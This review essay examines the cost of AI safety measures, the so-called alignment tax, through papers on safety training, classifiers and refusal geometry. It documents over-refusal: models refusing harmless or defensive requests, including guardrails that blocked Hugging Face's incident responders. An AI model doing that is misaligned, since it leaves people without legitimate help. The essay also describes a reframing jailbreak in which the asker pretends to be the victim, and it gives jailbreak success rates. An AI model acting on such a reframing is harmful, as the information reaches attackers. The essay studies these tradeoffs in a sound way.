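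The world model is necessary because most harm happens outside the computer. Proving that a chatbot never prints a particular word requires no knowledge of the world, but proving that its advice never injures anyone requires a model of what people do with advice. If that model is wrong, a flawless proof can certify a dangerous system. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps is actually safe with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a plan of 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 37%.

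They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by saying that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least writes them down. They are right, and writing the assumptions down makes them easier to criticise, but it doesn't make them true. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. It might show that such a model exists inside the AI, but a guarantee requires a model that people can inspect and trust. They concede that interpretability and accuracy may conflict when the model has to include human behaviour.

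The specification is at least as hard to get right. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from having none at all up to a complete formal description of everything humans might want in every context. Near-term examples are much more modest, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or software that provably translates a program into another language without changing what it does. A specification for a general assistant would need to define harm, and any gap between the definition and actual harm becomes dangerous when a capable AI optimises against that definition. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest leaving room for error by making specifications stricter than safety requires. For human behaviour, they suggest modelling a range of things people might do and checking the AI's plan against all of them.

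Each of these precautions makes the guarantee more trustworthy but also rules out more harmless actions. A household robot that had to be safe whatever the people around it did might never be allowed to carry a pan of hot soup. Dalrymple and colleagues believe that systems with guarantees could stay competitive with those without, but they argue only that this is plausible and do not measure how much capability a guaranteed system would lose.

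## Must safety and capability trade off?

A strict proof of safety reduces capability when it forbids harmless actions, but a tradeoff can arise without any proofs. Suppose an AI has to get a parcel across a city as quickly as possible. The fastest legal route takes 30 minutes and the fastest route that runs red lights takes 22, so forbidding the AI to run red lights adds eight minutes. An agent limited to safe means has fewer plans to choose from, and its best plan cannot beat the best plan of an agent that may use any means. Human checking also slows the AI, which has to wait while somebody reads its plan. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, suggests measuring such drawbacks as lost speed. For example, a precaution might be as burdensome as a 20% slowdown of all the developer's work.

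The parcel argument has two weaknesses. First, although the restricted agent cannot do better than the unrestricted one, it can do equally well. If the 22-minute route were legal, the rule about red lights would not slow the delivery. Second, the argument depends on the agent always finding the best plan on its list. Real agents miss good plans and choose bad ones, so a restriction can help them. A chess beginner who refuses to leave the queen undefended will probably win more games, although the rule forbids some brilliant sacrifices. Similarly, a coding agent that must make a backup before it deletes anything may finish more projects. The argument is therefore most convincing for an AI that plans extremely well.

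### Tradeoff dials

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues that every design for very capable AI comes with dials that developers can turn towards safety or capability. They can test a system for longer before releasing it, which takes staff and computing power away from building the next one. They can have people approve the system's plans, which slows it down and rules out any plan that people don't understand. They can withhold money, extra computers or unrestricted internet access from it. They can make it follow laws and customs more strictly, but a very strict system will pass up some harmless and effective actions.

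Making an AI system safer doesn't always make it less capable. Some testing finds faults that developers would want to fix anyway, so even a company that cared only about capability would do some testing. The tradeoff begins when testing goes beyond that amount.

A few examples cannot prove that every design has an adjustable tradeoff between safety and capability, but it is hard to imagine one that doesn't. Its developers would have to see no value in further checks, either because they were certain the system was safe, which seems unlikely for the first very capable systems, or because they thought it could fool every check they had. In the second case, they would still face the tradeoff when deciding whether to run the system at all.

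Byrnes concludes that having a dial is not enough reason to reject a proposal. He would reject one if the safe AI could never carry out some plans that an unsafe AI could, however much extra time, money or computing power it had, and if this left it unable to do superhuman research on AI safety. Otherwise he would compare proposals by the size of their alignment tax. His test distinguishes an AI that needs twice as long to design a vaccine from one that could never design it, because extra resources would help only the first.

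### The case for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (Berg et al., 2024) argues that the tax could fall below zero, the best case considered so far, because some techniques make an AI more capable by making it more aligned. Its survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers found that about 65% disagreed that advancing capability and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. The survey shows what researchers believe about their field, but their reasons matter more.

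Berg and co-authors' main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. RLHF made language models less toxic and far easier to use. Berg and co-authors point out that the major AI companies all adopted it, probably because they needed it to compete. They also credit rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, instead of only the final answer, with improving both reasoning and safety in OpenAI's o1 models. A commenter replied that OpenAI had never confirmed that it trained o1 this way. Berg and co-authors' most speculative hope is to give AI something like the processes behind human empathy, so that it automatically considers how its decisions affect others.

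A follow-up from February 2025, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, lists more techniques. One, by Mukherjee and colleagues, produces a set of models that balance helpfulness, harmlessness and humour in different ways, and it outperforms earlier methods on all three measures. This is good evidence that better methods can push the tradeoff frontier outward. But the models still form a frontier, since one model would be enough if more harmlessness never meant less humour.

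Several commenters asked what the alignment tax is measured against. One accepted that RLHF makes models more useful but doubted that its safety part does. If a company told its raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, it would probably get a model that was at least as capable and refused fewer requests. Another pointed out that alignment spending has a cost whenever the company knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability. Berg and co-authors answered that some alignment techniques may be the cheapest way to gain certain capabilities. If so, companies will adopt those techniques even if they don't care about safety, but whether the remaining safety measures impose a tax will still be an open question.

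Another objection was that even if safety work made AI more capable on average, a safe transformative AI could still be much harder to build than a dangerous one. Berg and co-authors accepted this. A company could gain from every alignment technique it had tried so far and still face a large alignment tax on transformative AI, the system that matters most.

One commenter thought that RLHF makes the alignment problem worse because it trains a model to avoid behaviour that people recognise as bad, leaving the failures they don't notice. Berg and co-authors replied that without such training, leading models would tell anyone how to make anthrax. Both points can be true, since the reply is about misuse and the objection is about hidden misalignment. RLHF is therefore decent evidence of a negative alignment tax for harms that raters can see, but very little evidence of one for other harms.

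According to a version of the parcel argument, an agent that pursues one goal can't get better at it by also serving somebody else's. The reply was that developers should build the agent so that other people's goals are among its own. This might make the agent better at cooperating, but it changes what the agent counts as success. A rival agent that ignored other people's goals could still deliver the parcel sooner.

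One of the more practical suggestions in the comments was to train models on synthetic data that illustrates human values or shows powerful AIs obeying people. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a related method, which adds synthetic data to the material a model first learns from. The paper reports a "marginal effect on general capabilities", which its authors hope to remove with minor changes. So far, the method seems to reduce capability slightly rather than improve it.

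Berg and co-authors think a good technique shifts the whole curve, as system E did in the example with four systems. They do not claim that tradeoffs will disappear, because developers then have to choose a point on the new curve.

### Young's geometry

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical theory that covers both positive and negative taxes. A language model represents the text it is processing as a list of *d* numbers, where *d* is often several thousand. The list marks a point in *d*-dimensional space, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. Young assumes that one direction in this space corresponds to safety and another to capability, with an angle α between them. Safety training moves the point by a distance of at most *B*, because developers usually penalise training that takes a model too far from where it started.

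Suppose the move has the full length *B* and makes an angle φ with the capability direction. The gain in capability, ΔC, is the part of the move that lies along the capability direction, which is *B* cos φ. The gain in safety, ΔS, is *B* cos(α − φ), or *B* cos α cos φ + *B* sin α sin φ. Since *B* cos φ is ΔC and *B* sin φ is √(*B*² − ΔC²), this becomes Young's formula:

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(*B*² − ΔC²)

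For any chosen change in capability, the formula gives the largest possible gain in safety. Moving in any other dimension would use up part of the budget without improving safety or capability. For *B* = 1, the formula gives the following results.

| Angle α | Capability change at greatest safety gain | Capability below the most capable option | Safety gain if capability stays fixed | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
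| 0° | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Whatever the angle between the safety and capability directions, a developer gets the largest possible safety gain, 1, by moving straight along the safety direction. At 60°, this move also raises capability by 0.5. At 120°, it lowers capability by 0.5 because the two directions partly oppose each other.

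These figures help settle the disagreement about RLHF. At 60°, the safest model is 0.5 more capable than the original, so the tax is negative if the original is the baseline. But a developer who cared only about capability could have used the same budget to gain 1, and the safest model is 0.5 less capable than that model. Berg and co-authors compare the trained model with the original, while the commenters compare it with the best model the company could have built instead. A developer deciding what to build next needs the second comparison, under which the tax is zero only at 0°.

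When the safety and capability directions are 60° apart, a developer still has to choose between the safest model, which gains 1 in safety and 0.5 in capability, and the most capable one, which gains 0.5 in safety and 1 in capability. A compromise gains 0.87 in each. At 120° the directions partly conflict, but both can still improve, with best equal gains of 0.5 each. Joint improvement is impossible only at 180°.

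Young defines the tax rate as cos² α, which measures how much safety a developer must give up to keep capability exactly the same. Because the cosine is squared, the rate is 0.25 both at 60°, where safety training adds capability, and at 120°, where it reduces capability. The rates match because keeping capability the same rules out gains as well as losses. Young covers the favourable case elsewhere in the theory, in a result called "negative tax". If a developer at 60° aims for a capability gain of 0.5 instead of no change, the greatest safety gain rises from 0.87 to 1.

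The lost sign causes a more serious problem at 0°. The formula then reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together and there is no tradeoff. Yet Young calls the tradeoff at this angle "linear and unavoidable" and describes angles near 0° as the hard case, in which each gain in safety reduces capability by nearly as much. That happens near 180° under Young's formula. The description would make sense if the safety direction pointed towards a danger that developers wanted to remove, but then the formula would need a minus sign. Anyone measuring tax rates in a real model should therefore also report the angle or its cosine.

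Measuring one capability at a time can also mislead. Suppose mathematics and coding each lie at 120° to safety, on opposite sides of it in the same plane. Each has a tax rate of 0.25, so a developer who had to preserve only one of them could still gain 0.87 in safety. Preserving both would rule out any gain, because the two directions span the whole plane, including the safety direction. Their joint tax rate is 1, twice the sum of the separate rates. If mathematics and coding pointed in the same direction, the joint rate would be only 0.25.

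Young applies the same geometry to conflicts between two safety goals and claims that holding a capability fixed can ease them. However, a constraint only removes options, so it cannot make better ones available. The conflict appears to ease because Young rescales each goal by how much of it is still achievable. For example, if two goals are at right angles and a capability lies at 60° to one and 120° to the other, holding the capability fixed reduces the angle between the goals from 90° to about 71° under Young's formula. In the original units, the best equal gains are 0.71 on each goal with or without the constraint.

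### The tax that larger models keep

Young divides the tax rate into a part that shrinks as models get larger and an irreducible tax that doesn't. The shrinking part arises because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so directions for unrelated concepts have to overlap slightly. If those directions are random, each unrelated capability adds an average of 1/*d* to the tax rate in a model with *d* dimensions, and *m* of them add about *m*/*d*. With an irreducible tax of 0.04 and 100 unrelated capabilities, the rate is about 0.14 in a model with 1,000 dimensions, 0.05 with 10,000 and 0.041 with 100,000.

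This works only if the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the model. If that number rose from 100 to 1,000 and then 10,000 in the same example, the total would stay at 0.14. The tax on each capability would still shrink as the model grew, but the increase in the number of capabilities would cancel out the reduction.

The irreducible tax comes from overlap between useful and harmful tasks. Young suggests that persuasive writing and manipulative writing use the same skills, such as working out what a reader believes and choosing an emotional framing. A chemist needs much the same knowledge to make useful compounds as to make dangerous ones. If so, neither a larger model nor a better design could fully separate the useful abilities from the harmful ones.

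These examples are convincing if safety means that an AI lacks a dangerous ability, but less so if it means that the AI doesn't use that ability to do harm. A chemistry teacher may know how to make explosives and never make any. Developers who want an AI to write persuasively without manipulating anyone have to influence how it uses its skills, which may not require removing them. Some lasting overlaps could also be helpful, since an AI that understands what people want is probably better both at serving them and at avoiding unwanted side effects. Young's squared measure ignores the sign of an overlap, so it would count even a helpful one as part of the irreducible tax.

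Young proposes measuring the tax on each task in several sizes of the same model and plotting it against the number of dimensions. If the tax on a task keeps falling, the overlap is incidental and larger models should remove it. If it levels off above zero, the overlap is intrinsic, and developers would have to change what they are training for. Young leaves the experiment to future work.

*The Alignment Veto* (2025) makes a similar comparison using a different measure. Its "safety tax" is how much more often models refuse sensitive questions about various countries than benign ones. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. Across 17 models of known size, the correlation between size and this difference was only 0.169, which could easily be due to chance. In two families of models, the difference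 grew with each successive stage of alignment training, so the training method seems to matter more than size. However, the 17 models differed in how their developers trained them as well as in size. Young's test would measure the angle between directions instead of refusal rates, and would compare models that differ only in size.

### What the geometry leaves out

Young assumes that developers already know which direction is safe. The theory estimates how much capability a model loses by moving in that direction, but if the direction is wrong, the model could lose very little capability and become no safer. Young treats safety mainly as a single direction because earlier researchers had found one direction that controls whether a model refuses a request.

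In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for such directions in 11 sets of requests, including requests for help with crimes, questions that lacked necessary information and tasks that the model could not do. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so a developer who moved a model along one direction when another was the right one would get only about half of the intended gain. Joad and colleagues also found that steering along any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. When steering made the model refuse harmful requests more often, it also made the model refuse harmless ones more often. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals.

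Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tried to isolate safety in the changes that training makes to a model's weights. In one experiment, they trained models on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful answers, then removed the part of the change that lay along the supposed safety directions. This made the models less harmful but also worse at mathematics, and it hurt their mathematics more than removing random directions did. They found no linear region specific to safety in any of five models. Both papers studied small open models, of nine billion parameters or fewer, so larger models may be different. But their results are good reasons not to trust an angle calculated from a single supposed safety direction.

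The theory is also local, meaning it describes only small changes to a model. As a model changes more, the directions may rotate. Even if they don't, the loss of capability can grow faster than the size of the change. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) studies steering, in which developers add a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal representation while it runs. Under the paper's assumptions, alignment at first rises in proportion to the strength of the steering, while the chance of answering unrelated questions correctly falls with the square of the strength. In that range, doubling the strength doubles the gain in alignment but quadruples the loss.

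Wolf and colleagues assume that steering affects unrelated questions at random, which roughly corresponds to an angle of 90°. Young's theory predicts no loss of capability at that angle, but Wolf and colleagues find a loss that grows with the square of the change. The two results nearly agree for small changes but differ for large ones, so an angle of 90° measured in the original model wouldn't show that a thorough safety overhaul could be done without reducing capability.

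Finally, Young's theory is about average behaviour, and training could raise average safety while leaving a rare prompt that makes the model do something disastrous. Young expects the alignment tax to be higher for a model that has to resist people who search for such prompts. Young also concedes that existing findings about the tax are not evidence for the theory, because any theory with an adjustable angle would fit them. For now, the geometry mainly shows that a tradeoff is not mathematically inevitable and that its size depends on something researchers could try to measure.

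### Advice that attackers can use too

Some tradeoffs depend on who is using an AI, not on its internal representations. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 5.5 refused when they asked for ways to make a coworker unhappy. When they instead claimed to suspect that a coworker was planning to upset them and asked what to look out for, it listed possible tactics with examples. Someone who wants to hurt a coworker can get the same list by pretending to be the target.

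They model the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which whatever one wins the other loses. Suppose a guard can protect one of two warehouses each night, and a thief can rob one. The owner loses 3 if the thief finds the left warehouse unguarded, 1 if he finds the right one unguarded, and nothing if he meets the guard. The owner's best strategy is to guard the left warehouse on three nights out of four, chosen at random. Her average loss is then 0.75 a night, whichever warehouse the thief chooses.

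Anyone could work this out, but in a game with thousands of options the players may not be able to find their best strategies unaided. Mattsson and colleagues give them an AI adviser that can. The difficult part is working out which options are worth using. If the thief also hears the AI tell the owner her best strategy, he can see which targets are worth robbing. He then only has to solve some linear equations to find a mix of targets that makes all of the owner's sensible choices equally costly to her. If he robs the left warehouse with probability *q*, the equation here is 1 − *q* = 3*q*, so he should rob it on one night in four.

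Mattsson and colleagues prove that three conditions cannot all hold in such games: (1) the AI always gives the defender enough information to find her best strategy, (2) in at least one game, it leaves the attacker unable to find his, and (3) everyone receives the same advice, along with everything they need to interpret it. Any two of these are compatible, provided that the attacker can't solve every game unaided. The AI can meet the first and second by advising the defender in private, the first and third by advising everyone, and the second and third by giving no advice.

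The result assumes that the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender and can solve linear equations, so he can use any advice she can. It also assumes that the AI knows nothing that distinguishes the two of them, and that the defender has no secret key for decoding the advice. The proof holds even though the AI is on the defender's side and understands the game perfectly. Solving alignment in Carlsmith's sense would not remove this conflict, because his definition excludes deliberate misuse by humans.

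The theorem doesn't establish how large the tradeoff is. An AI could withhold advice in a single game that the attacker couldn't solve alone and advise in all the others. It would then break the first condition only in that game and meet the other two. "Harm" also has a narrow meaning, since it only requires that the attacker can find his best strategy. An owner who follows the AI's advice loses 0.75 a night however clever the thief becomes. The danger is to people who face a well-advised attacker and have not taken the advice themselves.

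The disadvantage of public advice is clearer in another of their games. Two players search for a treasure in one of two places and split it if both find it. If neither knows where it is, each wins half of it on average. If only one player, the defender, knows, she always finds it and shares it half the time, so she wins three quarters on average. If the AI can only announce the location to both players, each is back to half, so it cannot help the defender.

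Public advice can sometimes help only one side. A third game has four equally likely situations. In two of them the result depends only on the defender's choice, and in the other two only on the attacker's. The defender's average winnings rise from a half to three quarters if the AI announces the situation only when her choice decides the result, but stay at a half if it always announces the situation. This resembles what Claude did when Mattsson and colleagues asked for an answer that would help only a sincere person. Claude said this was impossible but suggested keeping notes and talking to a manager, advice of little use to a bully. How much usefulness an AI must give up for safety in such cases depends on how much of the useful information would also help an attacker. An AI can probably share advice about locking doors with little risk, but not detailed instructions for breaking in.

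The theorem doesn't apply if the AI can tell users apart, because it can then advise only defenders. Companies already do this when they first release a powerful model only to organisations they have vetted. An AI could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an attacker. But an attacker can invent a story or behave well for several conversations until the AI trusts him. Whether he does depends on how much the advice is worth to him and how hard it is to imitate a defender.

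Private advice can even backfire when one side's loss is not exactly the other's gain. In one example, a defender who doesn't know a certain fact plays cautiously and receives 3. If the attacker knows that an AI will tell her the fact, he expects her to act on it and changes his move, and she receives only 2. She would do better if the AI could promise in advance to say nothing.

Vetting users also involves a tradeoff. A stricter check keeps out more attackers but turns away more honest people who cannot prove who they are, so a company must still decide how strict to be. A better check would ease this tradeoff, much as a better training method would.

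## What does safety cost in current systems?

Safety training can undo much of what a model has learned about reasoning. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) measured this loss in s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons step by step before answering. Its developers had made it by giving an ordinary chat model extra training in reasoning. This reasoning training raised the model's average score on three sets of hard mathematics and science questions from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it also raised the share of harmful questions that the model gave harmful answers to from 16.7% to 60.4%.

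Huang and colleagues then trained the model to refuse by making five passes through 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tried two sets of responses. Each SafeChain response begins with long reasoning, while each DirectRefusal response is a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
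| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

None of the four versions is both safer and more accurate than another, so they all lie on a frontier. SafeChain reduces harmful answers by 29.6 points and lowers accuracy by 7.1 points, or about a quarter of a point of accuracy for each point of harmful answers removed. Going from SafeChain to DirectRefusal removes another 30 points of harmful answers but lowers accuracy by a further 23.8 points, more than three times as much per point. After DirectRefusal, the model reasons worse than it did before reasoning training.

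Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. One of the three tests, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% after SafeChain is a difference of three problems. The losses also varied a lot between models. After SafeChain, a reasoning model from DeepSeek lost only one point on a set of science questions, but it still gave harmful answers to 42.1% of harmful questions, down from 50.7%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points with no gain in safety, as its harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

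Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so the examples resembled its own style. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists one method for lowering the tax, which freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. It also cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better tradeoff. But DirectRefusal had very short reasoning and did the most damage, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

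*Safety Tax* concludes that the tradeoff between safety and capability seems unavoidable when developers train a model for reasoning first and safety second. That conclusion is too strong because it rests on one training method, which adjusted every weight in the model and included no ordinary questions to help preserve its other abilities.

### Cheaper ways to teach refusal

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, compared that recipe with gentler ones on three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. With the crude recipe, Llama 3.1's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 54.5% to 9.3%. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had merely forgotten things would still score about 25% by guessing. Mou and colleagues read the outputs and found that such models often refused harmless requests. Accuracy scores count a refusal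 as a wrong answer, so part of a measured loss of capability may be excessive caution in a model that still has the knowledge.

The alternative is LoRA, a common technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For example, a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, but a typical LoRA addition might have 64,000. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show the difference ("jailbreaks" are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

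| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| All weights, safety examples only | 0.05% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| All weights, safety and ordinary examples | 16.3% | 68.8% | 61.4% |
| LoRA, safety examples only | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |

LoRA is better than the mixture of safety and ordinary examples on all three measures. The crude recipe stops more jailbreaks than LoRA, but a developer who used it to nearly eliminate the 7.8% of jailbreaks that still succeed with LoRA would lose about ten points in mathematics. LoRA caused similarly small losses in Llama 3.1, but it reduced Mistral-7B's MMLU score by 6% and its score for open-ended conversation by 5%.

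Developers who keep finding new jailbreaks also have to repeat the training. Mou and colleagues simulated this by adding the examples in three rounds. With LoRA, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded against Llama fell from 18.3% to 1.5%, while its conversation score fell slightly each round, from 7.43 to 7.16 out of 10. The total loss is small, but a model that stays in use for a year would likely need more than three rounds.

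Mou and colleagues explain why safety training with LoRA reduces capability so little by showing that its weight changes are largely at right angles to the directions the original weights use most. Ponkshe and colleagues, however, found no region of a model's weight changes that served safety alone. Both findings can be right, because Mou and colleagues compared safety training with what the model already did, while Ponkshe and colleagues compared it with training for other tasks.

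*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) restricts safety training to weight changes at right angles to the inputs that ordinary questions produce inside the model. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, *W*. The method runs 1,000 ordinary questions through the model and records the inputs that reach each layer, called *K*. It then allows only changes Δ to the weights for which Δ*K* = 0. The layer's output for the recorded inputs stays the same, because (*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK*. For example, if ordinary questions always produced a zero in the third position of the input, safety training could change how the layer responds to that position without affecting any ordinary question. Real models have hardly any positions or directions that ordinary questions never use, so the method also allows changes along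 the nearly unused ones.

On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the method reduced harmful responses from 7.5% to 0.2% for Llama 3 and from 13.8% to 0.5% for Qwen2.5. Most capability scores changed by less than a percentage point. Coding scores hardly changed, and Qwen2.5 gained slightly in mathematics. The largest drop in points was in Llama 3's instruction-following score, which fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. Llama 3's score on a set of olympiad problems fell by only 0.7 points, from 5.7% to 5.0%, but that is about an eighth of the problems it could solve.

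The method improved the tradeoff between safety and capability in two small models but did not eliminate it. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of ordinary questions from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their capability but became less safe, because protecting more inputs leaves fewer directions free.

All seven safety tests consist of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. The capability tests would expose such a model, but they might miss one that refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

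These measurements also use the model before safety training as their baseline. *SAVeR²* (2026) tries to avoid the tax by rewarding safe responses that a program can verify. It defines the tax as the drop in reasoning performance from the original model, and counts no tax if performance stays the same or improves. As with RLHF, this baseline leaves out whatever the developer could have gained by putting the same effort into improving reasoning.

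### Confidence without accuracy

Safety training can also damage a model's calibration, which benchmarks that count only right answers don't measure. A model is well calibrated if it is right about as often as its confidence suggests. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and only 50 are correct, its confidence is off by 40 percentage points, or 0.4. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) calculated the average gap, called calibration error, for seven open models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and it grew in all seven. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on a hard knowledge test fell only from 42.4% to 39.8%, but its calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53.

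This is a problem for users, who cannot tell the model's good answers from its bad ones, but safety training may not be the cause. Hu and colleagues used the companies' finished assistants, which had also been trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A company would want most of that training even if it had no interest in safety.

One proposed remedy is to average the weights of the raw model and the assistant. With Llama 3.1, a mixture containing 70% of the assistant scored 33.0% on a set of science questions, better than either the raw model (31.5%) or the assistant (29.1%). Its calibration error was 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the assistant. But the mixtures became more toxic as the share of the raw model increased, so the gains in accuracy and calibration came with some loss of safety.

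OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, reported losses on some benchmarks. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that training with human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), averaging model weights was the best of the remedies Lin's team tried, although a slight loss remained.

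### Two generations of classifiers

Developers can also leave a model's weights unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs, as Melo and colleagues proposed. Anthropic does this with Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that check for requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are trained on examples that another model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. This protection doesn't damage the model's reasoning, but it uses extra computing power and leads to refusals of some harmless requests.

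*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's classifiers, tested on Claude, raised the share of jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to over 95%. That version added 23.7% to computing use and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the second version added about 1% to computing use and refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

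Most of the saving in compute comes from checking in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already calculates while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation. If the probe flags a conversation, a classifier that uses more compute examines it. The probe can flag too many conversations without causing needless refusals, because a false alarm only leads to a second check. The new classifiers also read each answer together with the question, whereas the old ones judged them separately.

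Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their results, which the AI vendor OwnYourAI reproduces in a table, allow a fairer comparison than the headline figures because they include the old design under more similar conditions. A high-risk vulnerability is a method that got harmful detail out of the system on more than five of the eight target questions.

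| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.0050 | 0.050% |

The final design is better than the old one on all three measures, so the frontier has moved outward. In this comparison, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, a much smaller drop than in the headline comparison, which starts at 0.38%. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two-stage version without a probe, so a company that cared most about avoiding refusals might choose that version. The refusal rates are the share of all real traffic that the classifiers flagged, so they may include some correctly flagged requests.

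The evidence that the final design protects better is weaker than the evidence that it uses less computing power. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts against the final design and 13 in 695,000 against the old one. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The saving in computing power is far too large to be due to chance.

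### When the person refused is a defender

A classifier for weapons of mass destruction can be strict because few honest people need detailed help with nerve agents. Computer security is harder because defenders often need the same information as attackers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests and reserved fuller access for a small group.

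OpenAI has published figures for an earlier set of models that show how much such a restriction can matter. Its Daybreak programme gives vetted security professionals two levels of access. Daybreak Blue offers general models adapted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. OpenAI tested its standard model and the Blue and Red versions on requests such as linking several software flaws into one working attack. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026) reports that the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the Blue version 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, 95%. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*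 notes that its reporters could not verify OpenAI's figures.

Much of this gap is in usefulness rather than capability. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol, partly by training it to refuse less, so the standard model probably could have completed many of the requests it refused. The loss also falls almost entirely on a few people. For example, a researcher who needs to prove that a flaw is exploitable loses nearly everything the model could offer.

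Full access can bring large benefits. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a successor called GPT‑6 Cyber, again releasing it first to a limited group. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports that the model found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, all since patched. In the same article, researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open models with the safeguards removed.

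Hugging Face had already had a similar problem during the July attack by OpenAI's agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company relied largely on AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. Its analysts first tried leading commercial models, but SecurityBrief UK reports that the providers' guardrails blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code. 鲍's *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, a Chinese news report on an article by Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, says that one of the blocked tools ran on Anthropic's Claude Code. The analysts finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model they ran on their own computers.

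Kumari writes in *Decoded* that the commercial models could not distinguish a security team investigating an attack from someone planning one. Mattsson and colleagues describe the same problem, but in Kumari's case the attacking agents faced fewer restrictions than the defenders' models. OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' safeguards for the test, so refusals hampered only the defenders.

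Such a case would barely change the average refusal rate. Suppose security analysts account for one conversation in 10,000 and a safeguard refuses all of their requests. The overall refusal rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, although the model has become useless to the analysts. Hugging Face lost time and effort to this refusal, but it had another model to use and reported limited damage. A hospital under attack without such a model could lose much more. LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* quotes Hugging Face's advice to have one ready in advance.

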